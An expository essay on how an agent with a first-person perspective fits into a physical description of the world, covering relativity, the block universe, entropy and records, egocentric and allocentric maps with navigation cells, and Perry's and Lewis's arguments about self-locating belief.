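# Locating Agents and Their First-Person Perspectives in a Physical Description of the World

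## What a physical description contains and what it seems to leave out

Physics describes the world from no particular point of view. It relates events to one another in space and time, and a complete description would include every human body and everything each body does. People know and act from inside that world, and each has a place, a moment, a past to remember and a future to shape. Physicists and philosophers have asked how to find such an agent in the description, whether the description omits anything about who and where one is, and whether agents still have anything to decide if the future is as real as the past. Most of the vocabulary for discussing these questions comes from relativity and from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat and other large-scale behaviour by the motions of very many particles.

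Suppose a woman called Nora is walking along a coast and stops where the path forks. The left branch crosses the dunes to a beach, and the right branch climbs to a village. She hesitates for a few seconds, thinks about the weather, and goes left.

A physicist would break this scene into events. An event happens at one point in space and one instant, so four numbers locate it, three for the place and one for the time. A gull's cry reaching Nora's ear is approximately an event, and so is the firing of a nerve cell in her head. All the events at which Nora is present, from her birth to her death, form a line through four-dimensional spacetime, which physicists call her worldline. Her hesitation is a short stretch of that line, and her turn to the left is a bend in it. In *The Open Universe*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael holds that a description like this already includes the thinking, as a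 brain process that leads from perception to action. Ismael leaves aside the separate dispute over whether it also captures what the thinking feels like.

### Light cones and the missing "now"

If a light flashes at the instant Nora turns, one second later the light has spread to a sphere about 300,000 kilometres in radius, and the sphere keeps growing. In a diagram with time running up the page and one dimension of space left out, the growing sphere looks like a cone that opens upwards from the event of her turning. This cone is the event's future light cone. A matching cone below it, the past light cone, consists of the light rays that converge on the event. Since no signal or body travels faster than light, only events in or on the past cone could have influenced Nora's turn, and her turn can influence only events in or on the future cone. Relativists call the region outside both cones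 the absolute elsewhere.

In Newton's physics the time between two events is the same for everybody, so "the whole of space at this instant" has a definite meaning. It loses that meaning in Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905, because two observers in relative motion divide spacetime into instants differently. At a distance *d* along the line of motion, and at low speeds, their divisions differ by about *vd/c²*, where *v* is their relative speed and *c* is the speed of light.

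The disagreement is far too small to notice over a few kilometres but large over intergalactic distances. *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with an example from the physicist Roger Penrose. Alice and Bob pass each other in the street, each walking at 4 kilometres an hour. Alice is walking towards the Andromeda galaxy, about two million light years away, and Bob is walking away from it. The events in Andromeda that are simultaneous with their meeting for Alice happen about 5¾ days later than those that are simultaneous with it for Bob. If Andromeda's inhabitants launch a space fleet between those times, the launch has already happened according to Alice but not yet according to Bob, and no experiment favours one of them over the other.

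People nevertheless agree well enough about what is happening now. The physicist James Hartle (2013) explains in *The Physics of 'Now'* that this is because they live close together, they move slowly compared with light, and human perception blurs anything shorter than about a tenth of a second. Light crosses a room in a tiny fraction of that time. The shared "now" is therefore a good approximation locally, but not across the universe. The philosopher Carl Hoefer (2023) observes in *Notes to Causal Determinism* that "the present" does not appear in any physical theory's description of the world, although the directions towards the past and future do.

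### The block universe

Philosophers have three main views of what exists in time. Presentists hold that only the present exists. Defenders of the growing block hold that the past and present exist, and that more comes to exist as things happen. Eternalists hold that past, present and future events all exist alike, and that "now" marks a position in time just as "here" marks a position in space. The eternalists' four-dimensional world, which has no privileged now, is called the block universe. In *From Physical Time to Human Time*, Ismael (2015) treats it as a view of the whole of history from no particular moment. The block universe contains Nora's turn at the fork and her eightieth birthday, and both are equally real.

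Presentism and the growing block both require one special slice of spacetime to mark the edge of what exists. Relativity allows infinitely many slices through any event and provides no test for picking one out. In the 1960s the physicist Wim Rietdijk and the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this to argue for the block universe. The argument assumes that whatever is past or present for Alice is settled, so the launch of the fleet is settled. If Carol is in Andromeda on Alice's slice and walking towards Earth, whatever is present for Carol should be settled too. Her slice meets the Earth some days after Alice and Bob met, so those later days on Earth are also settled. With suitable speeds, the same reasoning applies to any future event.

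The philosopher Howard Stein rejected the argument in 1968. The launch and the meeting lie outside each other's light cones, so neither can affect the other, and Alice seems to add only a choice of coordinates when she calls the launch "past". Stein proposed that an event is definite relative to Nora at an instant if it lies in or on her past light cone at that instant. This relation has the properties that "has already become" should have. If one event is definite relative to a second, and the second relative to a third, then the first is definite relative to the third. Every event is definite relative to itself, and many events are not yet definite relative to Nora. The drawback is that an event's present contains only that event. Craig Callender objects that talk of becoming is meaningful only if an event shares its present with at least one other event.

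Stein's construction seems enough to show that relativity does not prove the block universe, though relativity does make the rival views much harder to state. Ismael and Hartle both start from the four-dimensional picture, which people tend to misread by imagining the block as an object in front of them, with the future parts already laid out. Ismael (2023), in *Rethinking Time and Determinism*, points out that this brings in a second time, outside the block, in which someone could look at it. There is no such time. Nora's eightieth birthday exists at its own date, but it is not "already there" on the morning of her walk, because "already" would mean "by that morning", and the birthday has not happened by then.

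### A future that exists, a future that is determined, a future that someone could know

Arguments about agency often run these three ideas together, and they come apart quite easily.

Eternalists assert that the future exists. Determinists assert that the laws and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at every other time. "Fix" here means logical entailment, so only one history is consistent with the laws and that state. *Libertarian freedom in an eternalist world?* (2022) argues that eternalism implies nothing about how one slice of the block relates to the next. If eternalism entailed determinism, two possible worlds with the same laws and the same first slice would have to share their whole history, and the mere existence of later slices does not require that. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, for example, a full description of a radium atom yields only a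 probability that it will decay within the hour. A block universe can contain the atom's decay at 3:14 p.m. even though nothing earlier fixed it. Conversely, a presentist can accept deterministic laws, holding that tomorrow does not exist but that the laws and today's state fix what will happen then.

Determinism also differs from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. If Nora were fated to reach the beach, she would end up there even if she chose the village, whereas under determinism she reaches it because she chose it, and her choice is one of the events that the laws connect. In most deterministic theories, the state of the world today fixes the past as well as the future.

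Fixing even a small part of the future requires the state of a large part of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of someone who notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a while longer. The starlight entered the solar system only a day or so before, so even a perfect description of the solar system a month earlier would not have fixed that decision. One would need the state of everything within a light month. Ismael generalises the point. A minute after Nora stops at the fork, her past light cone includes events that were outside it when she stopped, and the laws together with her earlier past leave open what those events are. So even under deterministic laws, the contents of her past light cone when she stops do not fix her next minute. Her next minute would be fixed by the data on a Cauchy surface, a slice through all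 of spacetime whose data, under deterministic laws, fix everything before and after it. In special relativity, no event has a whole Cauchy surface in its past.

Nobody knows whether the actual world is deterministic. Even Newtonian mechanics, the standard example of a deterministic theory, seems to have exceptions. The philosopher John Norton described a dome on which Newton's laws allow a ball at rest at the top either to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment, though some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. Special relativity is more compatible with determinism, but many models of general relativity violate it. Quantum mechanics is deterministic on some interpretations and indeterministic on others.

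The future can be determined without being knowable, because knowability depends on somebody's access to the future. Pierre-Simon Laplace linked determinism and knowability in 1820 by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position and could calculate the rest, and the two ideas have been associated ever since. On a frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle, the ball obeys deterministic laws, but each bounce off the obstacle magnifies small differences, so two almost identical shots soon follow wildly different paths. No player could forecast the ball's path, even though the laws fix it. Conversely, much large-scale behaviour would be predictable even in an indeterministic world, because chance events among atoms tend to average out.

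### Why the beach holds records of the past

Nora walks onto a beach and leaves a line of footprints. An hour later, a stranger can use them to work out where she came down off the dunes and how long her stride was. The stranger can't work out the same things about the next person who will walk there by looking at the sand. The basic laws of physics do not account for this difference, since they are symmetric in time, at least to the accuracy that matters for everyday life. If a film of particles obeying those laws were run backwards, the motion it showed would obey them too.

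The standard explanation uses two levels of description. A microstate gives the exact position and momentum of every particle. These six numbers per particle together define a single point in an abstract space called phase space. A macrostate gives only coarse features, such as the temperature and the visible shape of the sand, and is compatible with a whole region of phase space. Entropy measures the size of that region by the formula *S = k log W*, where *W* is the region's volume and *k* is a constant. Because of the logarithm, a modest difference in entropy corresponds to an enormous difference in volume. Crisp footprints have lower entropy than level sand because far fewer arrangements of the grains form a foot-shaped hollow than a roughly flat surface.

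Ismael adopts an account from the philosopher David Albert, who in 2000 added two assumptions to the dynamical laws:

- **The statistical postulate.** Given a system's macrostate, the probability that its microstate lies in some part of the corresponding region is proportional to the volume of that part.
- **The past hypothesis.** The universe was in a state of very low entropy in the distant past.

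If we start with the beach as it looks an hour after Nora's walk and use the laws and the statistical postulate to work forwards, almost all of the volume leads to footprints that blur and fill in. This kind of calculation easily gives general expectations, such as that ice melts in warm water or that cream disperses in coffee, but it gives hardly any detail about who will walk where.

Because the laws are symmetric, the same two ingredients also imply that the footprints were probably more blurred an hour ago than they are now, and that they sharpened through an extraordinary coincidence in the motion of the grains. Nobody believes this, and the past hypothesis rules it out. If the history also has to begin in a state of very low entropy, it is overwhelmingly probable that a foot pressed into the sand. Together, the low-entropy beginning and the present hollow in the sand narrow down what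 happened in between. Albert's account has no matching assumption about the far future, so calculations about the future rest on the present macrostate alone. That is why the sand carries a detailed record, or trace, of Nora and none of tomorrow's walkers. Ski tracks, fossils and bones in the ground are records for the same reason.

Hartle uses "record" more broadly, for anything that correlates strongly with an event at another time, so he counts a table of future eclipses as a record of the future. But someone has to compute such a table, whereas a footprint forms in sand without computation. Hartle also notes a related asymmetry, that radiation travels away from its source towards the future, so everything Nora sees comes from her past light cone. He traces both asymmetries to the boundary conditions of the universe, a big bang at one end and endless expansion at the other.

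The past hypothesis does not follow from the laws, and specialists disagree about its form and about whether to apply it to the whole universe or to isolated parts of it. Ismael's argument depends only on one consequence of the hypothesis, that the visible surroundings contain a lot of information about their own past. Any adequate rival would have to have the same consequence.

### Two questions about Nora

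Suppose the description is finished and includes the fork, the decision, the footprints and the stranger. Ismael lists four features of experienced time that it still seems to lack. One is asymmetry, the difference between ordinary processes and the same processes in reverse, which statistical mechanics has made good progress in explaining. The others are flow (the world seems to be changing at any given moment), passage (what was future becomes present and then past) and openness (there seem to be many possible futures and only one past). The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recalled Einstein worrying that the Now means something special to people that physics cannot capture. Carnap replied that physics could describe the order of events, that psychology could describe and explain people's experience of them, and that no theoretical question would then remain.

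Even the complete description seems to leave Nora with at least one question. She could have it in front of her and still wonder which of its worldlines is hers, and which point on that line is now. She has the same trouble with a map of the coast until she finds her position on it. She needs indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. What does it take to say which part of the described world is me, here, now?

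The other question is how Nora can choose and act at the fork if she is wholly inside the description. Her deliberation is a physical process like the tide, and in a block universe her left turn exists as fully as anything else. She is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the world she represents and acts on, made of the same stuff and subject to the same laws. She is also what Hartle calls an information gathering and utilizing system (IGUS), a physical system that records its surroundings and uses the records to guide its behaviour, as some robots do.

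## Maps with and without a point of view

Nora's map shows a lighthouse 400 metres due north of a chapel. When she looks up, the lighthouse is ahead of her and to the right. The map represents the lighthouse's location allocentrically, and her view represents it egocentrically.

An allocentric representation places things relative to one another, without reference to its user. An egocentric representation places them relative to the user, whose body supplies the starting point and the directions "ahead" and "left". *Space, time and objects*, by the philosopher Rick Grush, gives an example of an allocentric thought: the Arc de Triomphe stands between the Obelisk and the Grande Arche. A person could think this anywhere in the world. An allocentric map can also include its own user. Nora might appear on hers as an object at the fork, and the map remains allocentric as long as nothing marks that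 object as the person holding it.

An egocentric map can record objective facts. The lighthouse really is ahead of Nora and to her right, and a stranger with a tape measure could check it. An allocentric map can be wrong, or can leave out everything its maker didn't care about. The contrast between egocentric and allocentric maps is therefore different from the contrast between subjective and objective representations of space, although many writers describe it that way, as Pete Mandik observes in *Objectivity Without Space* (1998). It also differs from the contrast between private and public. A rat may have an allocentric map in its brain that no other animal can consult, while a car's navigation screen displays an egocentric view to all the passengers.

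### Converting a map into a view

Suppose the map gives positions in metres east and north of a car park. Let *x* be the position of a landmark, *a* the position of an agent, and *θ* the agent's heading, measured anticlockwise from east. Subtracting *a* moves the starting point from the car park to the agent. Rotating the result by −*θ* then lines up the axes with the direction the agent is facing. If *R* stands for rotation, the landmark's egocentric coordinates are

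*e* = *R*(−*θ*)(*x* − *a*).

For a landmark *E* metres east and *N* metres north of the agent, this gives

ahead = *E* cos *θ* + *N* sin *θ*
left = *N* cos *θ* − *E* sin *θ*,

where a negative number for "left" means that the landmark is to the right.

Nora is at (200, 0) and faces north, so her heading is 90°. The lighthouse is at (500, 400), which is 300 metres east and 400 metres north of her. Since cos 90° is 0 and sin 90° is 1, the lighthouse is 400 metres ahead of her and 300 metres to her right. A second walker, Omar, is at (900, 100) and faces west, so his heading is 180°.

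| Landmark | Position on the map | For Nora | For Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | (500, 400) | 400 ahead, 300 right | 400 ahead, 300 right |
| Chapel | (500, 0) | 0 ahead, 300 right | 400 ahead, 100 left |

The lighthouse has the same egocentric coordinates for both walkers, although they are standing about 700 metres apart. Someone who knew only that the lighthouse was 400 metres ahead and 300 to the right could not tell which of the two positions was theirs. They could tell if they also knew the chapel's egocentric coordinates, which differ between the two walkers.

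The two walkers also agree about how the landmarks are arranged. The lighthouse is 400 metres further ahead than the chapel for Nora and 400 metres further to the right for Omar, so the separation is 400 metres for both, as it is on the map. This holds for any pair of landmarks, because the agent's position cancels out when we subtract one landmark's coordinates from the other's, and a rotation doesn't change lengths. The angles between landmarks stay the same too. Which landmarks are near, ahead or on the left varies from one agent to another, and the map shows these facts as relations, such as the chapel's being near Nora.

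An agent who knows *a* and *θ* can also reverse the conversion, using *x* = *a* + *R*(*θ*)*e*. Nora can work out these two values if she recognises both landmarks. The line from the chapel to the lighthouse points straight ahead in her view and due north on the map, so she is facing north. The lighthouse is therefore 300 metres east and 400 metres north of her, which puts her at (200, 0).

### Why an agent needs both, and a link between them

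Nora can't set off for (500, 400) until she knows which way it is from where she is standing, so she needs egocentric directions to act. But those directions change with every step and turn, and Omar can't use them. A representation that stays the same while she moves helps her plan a route through places she can't see, or tell Omar where to meet her.

It is less obvious that Nora needs a stored map. She could instead keep a list of egocentric positions and update it as she moves. If she walks 100 metres forward, she subtracts 100 from every "ahead" value, and if she turns, she rotates every position. The psychologists Wang and Spelke (2000) argue that people track objects mostly in this way. In their experiments, people learned where several objects were, then pointed to them without seeing them, both before and after being disoriented by turning around. After disorientation, their errors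 differed from one object to the next, which suggests they had lost track of where the objects were relative to one another. If they had kept a lasting map and lost only their heading, they should have been wrong by the same angle for every object. However, disorientation had little effect on how consistently they pointed to the corners of the room, so they seem to keep a lasting representation of the room's shape. On this evidence, people have both kinds of representation but store less in the allocentric one than the phrase "a map in the head" suggests.

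Gareth Evans thought that the link between the two kinds of map was necessary even for thinking about a particular object. Suppose Nora sees an eagle and thinks, "that eagle is hunting". As Hilary Putnam explained in his London Review of Books review of Evans's book, seeing the eagle gives her a rough ability to locate it relative to her body and an ability to locate it in public space. She needs the second ability because she has to know which eagle she is thinking about, and its location is what distinguishes it from another eagle just like it. Evans applied the same idea to thoughts about oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*, he held that having a conception of oneself involves understanding that one is an object among many in an objective world. *Self, World and Space* (Grush 2000) develops this into an account of how a brain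 could come to represent itself as a subject.

In *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought*, Adrian Cussins imagines a thinker that does without the egocentric side. He calls it a Fregean Angel, after the logician Gottlob Frege. If Nora passes two identical huts, she can think of one as the hut on her left and the other as the hut on her right. The Angel can tell them apart only by their positions in a frame, so it would need the frame of its entire world laid out before it, like a drawing with its border. Human beings never have that. They identify places by the objects in them, and objects by their places, while moving around. Cussins takes this to count against a popular reading of Evans, on which thought from no point of view could exist independently of experience.

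John Campbell distinguishes two ways in which a thinker can grasp what spatial relations mean for causes and effects. An engaged thinker shows this grasp in action, for instance by stepping around an obstacle. A detached thinker reflects on how objects in general move and collide, and treats their own body as one more object. Bill Brewer (1994), in *Thoughts about Objects, Places and Times*, gives a reason not to equate engaged thought with egocentric representations or detached thought with maps. He uses a single representation of Oxford both to work out which of several colleagues will reach a building first and to find his own way home past the supermarket. Another person might manage only one of these tasks. Some patients with neglect, a condition in which brain damage makes people ignore one side of space, have fairly complete map-like knowledge of familiar places, and Brewer suggests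 that they might reason well with it yet get lost on the street. If he is right, the distinction depends on how people use a representation, and having an allocentric map does not by itself make someone a detached thinker.

### The "you are here" mark

Ismael (2011), in *Précis of The Situated Self*, describes how a mind could connect the two forms. The mind builds a model of the world from sensory information and treats its own situation as a free parameter, a value the model leaves open and the mind must keep filling in. Filling it in is like putting a red dot on a map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* uses the same image for beliefs about who and where one is. Adding any amount of detail to the map seems unable to replace these beliefs.

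The dot works because it is a fixed point, a place where a representation and the thing represented coincide. If Nora lays her map flat on the ground anywhere on the coast it covers, exactly one point of the map lies directly above the place it represents. Ismael compares this with temperature scales. Minus 40 degrees is the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and someone who knows this can use it to line up the two scales.

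They also need to know that a Celsius degree is 1.8 times as large as a Fahrenheit degree. In a review of *The Situated Self*, the philosopher Robert Rupert (2007) argues against Ismael that one point of correspondence does not show how the rest of a map matches the rest of the world. Nora's dot supplies *a*, but without *θ* and the scale of the map she still doesn't know which way to walk. Ismael acknowledges that the fixed point is enough only when the user can identify everything else by its relation to that point. Rupert complains that the book explains too little about how a mind gets the other information it needs.

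Rupert also objects to Ismael's view that a representation counts as an inner red dot because of how it helps to determine the agent's movements. Suppose a man wants to leave a room. One of his brain states represents the door, and another represents a place in the room. On this view, the second state marks *his* place if it makes his body move from there towards the door. But this explanation assumes that he already has a desire about a door, so it can't be the most basic account of how mental states come to be about things. The objection is a bigger problem for Ismael's broader attempt to explain reference than for the narrower claim that an agent locates itself by using a representation in a certain way, and that no special extra fact has to appear on the map.

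Grush's work supplies some of the missing mechanism. He compares the brain to a ship's navigation team. The team knows the captain's orders, how ships move, and what bearings it would measure from any given position. It doesn't know the currents or the errors in its instruments. At each step, the team predicts the ship's new position from the old one and the orders, calculates the bearings it should measure there, and compares them with the actual bearings. It then moves its estimate part of the way from the predicted position towards the position calculated from the actual bearings. If the predicted position is 100 metres past a buoy, the position calculated from the bearings is 110 metres past it, and the two are equally reliable, the best estimate is 105 metres. Engineers call the standard version of this procedure a Kalman filter. Calculating the expected bearings from a position on the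 chart is the same kind of calculation as converting Nora's map into her view. Grush proposes that in the brain, motor commands correspond to the captain's orders, and an internal model of the body and its surroundings makes the predictions.

### Cells for place, direction and boundaries

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from single cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, while rats moved about. Some of the cells, now known as place cells, fired when the rat was in one place and were mostly silent elsewhere. In a neighbouring region, researchers later found head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the animal's head points in one direction, wherever the animal is. Jeffrey Taube and colleagues tested such cells in 1990 by putting rats in a cylinder with a white card on the wall. When they moved the card, the cells' preferred directions turned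 with it, so the cells were tracking direction relative to a landmark, not magnetic north.

In the formula's terms, place cells carry information about *a*, and head-direction cells carry information about *θ*. O'Keefe (1994), in *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality*, adds that information about the animal's speed also reaches this part of the brain. He treats place, direction and speed as the ingredients for a map that an animal could navigate by.

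Other cells respond to where things are relative to the animal. In 2020 Andrew Alexander, Michael Hasselmo and colleagues reported that many cells in the rat retrosplenial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, fired when a wall was at a certain distance and direction from the rat, such as close by on its left, whichever wall it was. The cells kept this preference when the rats explored different open arenas. In 2021 Lukas Kunz and colleagues reported similar cells in people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. As these people moved through a virtual landscape on a screen, some cells fired according to the direction of a particular spot in the landscape relative to the person.

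The retrosplenial findings fit a model that Neil Burgess described in *Spatial Cognition and the Brain* (2008). In this model, the hippocampus and the areas around it provide allocentric representations, the parietal lobe provides egocentric ones, and the retrosplenial cortex and a neighbouring region let the two interact. The human findings complicate this division, because Kunz and colleagues found their egocentric cells in the medial temporal lobe, which the model associates with allocentric representations. All of these experiments show that the firing of cells correlates with places or directions. An experimenter can use that activity to work out where a rat is, but further evidence is needed to show that the rat's brain uses it in the same way.

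### Perspectives in time

Grush draws the same distinction for time. The thought that the Second World War came after the First is allocentric, since it is equally true whenever anyone thinks it. The thought that a traffic light is about to turn red is egocentric. To convert an allocentric time into an egocentric one, we subtract the time of the thought, *n*, from the time of the event, *t*.

Suppose Nora stands at the fork at 2:30, reaches the beach at 3:00, and is home by 5:00, and the tide turns at 4:00. When she is at the fork, her arrival at the beach is 30 minutes ahead and the tide will turn in 90 minutes. When she is at home at 5:00, she arrived at the beach 120 minutes ago and the tide turned 60 minutes ago. From both perspectives, the tide turns an hour after she arrives. A timetable records this order and spacing of events.

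Ismael (2017), in *Passage, Flow, and the Logic of Temporal Perspectives*, builds an account of experienced time from temporally embedded momentary perspectives. Each is a person's view of history at one moment, but the view covers more than an instant. Someone watching a long pass in football sees the ball moving in a certain direction at a certain speed, and direction and speed belong to intervals, not instants. Estimates of the interval that perception covers range from 25 to 240 milliseconds, and memory and expectation extend the view much further. By contrast, a machine that steers by an internal map of space but keeps no record of its past passes through a series of states, none of which represents time.

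Perspectives also contain earlier perspectives. At the fork, Nora looks forward to the beach. On the beach she sees it, and at home she remembers both the beach and having looked forward to it. Because she can compare what she expected with what happened, she can be disappointed or relieved. She also assumes that the afternoon she expected is the one she remembers, just as someone who walks around a table assumes it is one table seen from several sides. In order, these momentary perspectives make up an evolving point of view. According to Ismael, the block universe describes what is invariant across all the momentary perspectives.

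This gives an answer to a puzzle that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart published in 1908. Events stand in a permanent order of earlier and later, which McTaggart called the B-series. They also seem to be past, present or future, which he called the A-series. McTaggart argued that the two could not be combined, because the same event would have to be future, present and past. Ismael replies that there is a separate A-series for each moment. Nora's arrival is future relative to 2:30 and past relative to 5:00, and these don't conflict, just as the chapel can be on Omar's left and Nora's right. "Now" is the fixed point that lines up each perspective with the calendar, and it refers to a different time in each.

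The same account explains two of the features that seemed to be missing from physics. The world seems to flow at each moment because perception represents change directly. Time seems to pass because people notice that their perspective on the same events has changed. Ismael denies that either is an illusion, just as it is no illusion that houses go by the window of a moving train. People would be mistaken only if they thought that an event was past in itself, and Ismael argues that they show they don't think this when they use calendars without trouble.

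### Where time is unlike space

Nora can walk back to the fork, but she can't go back to 2:30. Brewer notes that knowing the way home can guide an animal back there, whereas knowing how long ago something happened can't guide it back to that event. Such knowledge may still guide behaviour in other ways, for instance if an animal's place in the mating order depends on the time since puberty. Agents also can't turn around in time. In space they can face any direction, so the conversion has to include a rotation, but in time they all remember the past and make decisions about the future. Subtracting *n* treats an hour ago and an hour ahead alike, so it can't explain this difference between past and future. The explanation has to come from the physics of records and action, and from how agents like Nora use them.

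Nothing moves through time in the way that Nora's body moves along the coast. For her to have moved is for her to be at the fork at one time and on the beach at another. A "now" that moved from 2:30 to 3:00 in the same sense would need a second time dimension, which the block universe doesn't have. Ismael suggests that the picture of a moving "now" is tempting because experience is spread out in time, the same dimension it represents.

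According to relativity, observers in relative motion, like Alice and Bob, disagree about the time and distance between two events. They agree on *c*²*T*² − *D*², where *T* is the time and *D* the distance between the events. Specifying a perspective completely therefore requires a place, a time and a state of motion.

The philosopher Oliver Pooley objects that accounts of this kind do not take the passage of time seriously, because they leave out any process in which the universe itself comes into being. Ismael answers that they take passage seriously as a feature of experience, and that whether the whole universe also has a privileged present is a question for physics. It seems right to leave that question to physics. Nora's view and Omar's both follow from a map with no centre, so explaining what they see doesn't require the coast to have one. The coast could still have a centre, and someone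 who believes in a cosmic present can make the same point about time. But they would need evidence for a cosmic present other than the experience of time passing, since the account without one also predicts that experience.

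## What someone who knew every physical fact might still not know

Nora found her place on the map by recognising two landmarks. Even with a complete description of the world, she would still need to know who she was in it and what time it was. Two philosophers argued in 1979 that no amount of information about what the world is like can replace this kind of knowledge. Most of the later debate is about their examples.

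### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them they were making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Then he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing and stopped to straighten the sack in his own cart.

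Perry already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but then he came to believe that he himself was making it. "John Perry is making a mess" doesn't capture the new belief, because it would have made him stop only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Longer descriptions have the same problem. If he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, he would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. And if he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket but forgotten both, the description wouldn't fit him, although he would still be right that he was making a mess.

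Perry therefore calls "I" an essential indexical. If we replace it with any other term, we no longer explain why he stopped, unless we add another belief that contains "I". The same is true of "now". A professor knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but he gets up only when he realises that it is starting now.

Having a belief about the right person isn't enough either. If there were mirrors at the ends of the aisle, Perry might see his own reflection, take it for somebody else, and think "he is making a mess". That belief would be true and about Perry, but it would make him walk faster.

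Perry's solution is to separate what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, so they all check their carts, although each has a belief about a different person. Someone watching Perry from the next aisle can share his belief about himself but be in a different state, and so leave their own cart alone. People also have to change state to keep the same belief over time. The professor thinks first that the noon meeting will begin, then that it is beginning, then that it has begun, and he prepares, hurries or apologises accordingly.

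### Two gods

The shopper was missing some ordinary information, such as whose sack was torn. David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes a case in which the same kind of ignorance remains even though no such information is missing. Two gods know exactly which possible world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and scatters manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and hurls thunderbolts. Both know all of this, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they might see every part of their world equally well, so they could not tell from what they see where they are looking from.

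The argument runs as follows:

1. Each god knows every true proposition about his world, where a proposition is a claim about what the world is like that is true or false for everyone in it.
2. Neither god knows which of the two he is.
3. A god who found out would know something that he hadn't known before.
4. Since he already knew every true proposition, what he found out is not a proposition.
5. A complete impersonal description of a world, whether in physics or in any other science, consists of propositions.
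6. So someone could know the complete description and still not know who, where or when they are.

Haecceitists, who think that two worlds can differ merely in who is who, could deny the first premise. They might say that a second possible world is just like the first except that the gods have traded places, and that neither god knows which of these worlds is his. Lewis replies that we can tell the gods this too. A god who knows that he is in the first world could still be living on either of its two mountains, for all he knows.

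One could also doubt that such gods are possible. Human beings usually do find out where they are, and Lewis explains how with an example of Perry's. An amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the library at Stanford, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. He may learn from the books that exactly one person is in a certain perceptual situation, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, on the sixth floor. He can then work out who and where he is, because he can tell that he is in that situation himself. But his belief that he is in that situation is already about his own position, and he didn't get it from the books. Nora also started from what she could see around her. If Lewis is right, people never locate themselves from the description alone.

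### Centred worlds

Philosophers often represent a belief by the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone rules out the worlds where it doesn't. This method can't represent what the gods don't know, because each has already ruled out every world but one.

Lewis needs something more specific than a possible world, and he takes it from a suggestion by the philosopher W. V. Quine. A cat is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Suppose a possible world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. Does the cat want that world or fear it? Quine proposed marking a position in the world. The cat wants the world as centred on the cat on the roof, and fears the same world as centred on the other cat.

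A centred world is a possible world *w* together with an individual *i* in it and a time *t*, written ⟨*w*, *i*, *t*⟩. It has to include a time because someone can know who they are and still not know when it is. Lewis's example is an insomniac who knows he is lying awake all night on a particular date, and wonders at 3:49 what time it is.

If *W* is the gods' world, the god on the tallest mountain starts with two possibilities, ⟨*W*, tallest, *t*⟩ and ⟨*W*, coldest, *t*⟩. When he finds out who he is, only the first is left. *W* was the only world compatible with what he knew both before and after, so he has ruled out a centre but no world. A belief about glue, by contrast, rules out whole worlds, with every centre in them. Lewis concludes that all belief locates the believer among worlds, within a world, or both. He calls it belief *de se*, about oneself.

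Centres affect decisions. Suppose Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is at Stanford, where the way out is downstairs, and the other is in the Widener Library at Harvard, where the way out is upstairs. Each can go up or down.

| What the two amnesiacs do | If Lingens is at Stanford | If Lingens is at Widener |
|---|---|---|
| Both go down | he gets out | he stays lost |
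| Both go up | he stays lost | he gets out |
| Stanford down, Widener up | he gets out | he gets out |
| Stanford up, Widener down | he stays lost | he stays lost |

Each row is one kind of world. In the first two rows, the result for Lingens depends on which amnesiac he is, so to choose well he has to rank positions within worlds rather than whole worlds.

As *The philosophical significance of the De Se* (2017) explains, Perry and Lewis argued that accepting this means giving up one of two assumptions philosophers had made: that different people can believe the same thing, and that what they believe is true or false absolutely. Lewis gives up the second. On his view, a madman named Heimson who thinks he is David Hume believes just what Hume believed, but Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. Giving up the first assumption instead would mean that "I am making a mess" expresses a thought that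 only the speaker can have.

### Doubts about whether indexicals are special

In *The Inessential Indexical*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever say they think these examples show much less than philosophers have supposed. They treat them as cases of Frege's puzzle, which arises when someone thinks of one thing in two ways without realising it is one thing. Suppose Nora has heard that the old battery is closed, but sets off to visit the fort because she doesn't know they are the same place. We can explain her walk by saying she thinks the fort is open, but the explanation fails if we replace "the fort" with "the old battery". This explanation contains no indexical, so perhaps Perry's failed replacements don't reveal anything special about "I". Ofra Magidor calls the special status of "I"-beliefs a myth, and argues against Lewis's move from worlds to centred worlds.

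The comparison seems to fit the supermarket case better than the case of the two gods. Anyone could end Nora's confusion by writing in her guidebook that the fort and the old battery are the same building. But no such sentence would help both gods if they shared a book. "You are the god on the tallest mountain" would be true for one reader and false for the other. They already know any sentence that is true for both, such as "the god on the tallest mountain throws manna".

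Andreas Stokke distinguishes the claim that people need thoughts about themselves in order to act from the claim that such thoughts require a new theory of belief. In *Understanding 'I'*, their review of a book by José Bermúdez, Cappelen and Dever (2017) deny that all action requires thoughts about oneself. A father who sees that his daughter is in danger, and believes that she will be safe if the door is closed, can close it without thinking about himself. In their model, an agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and an intention leads to movement when it matches one of them.

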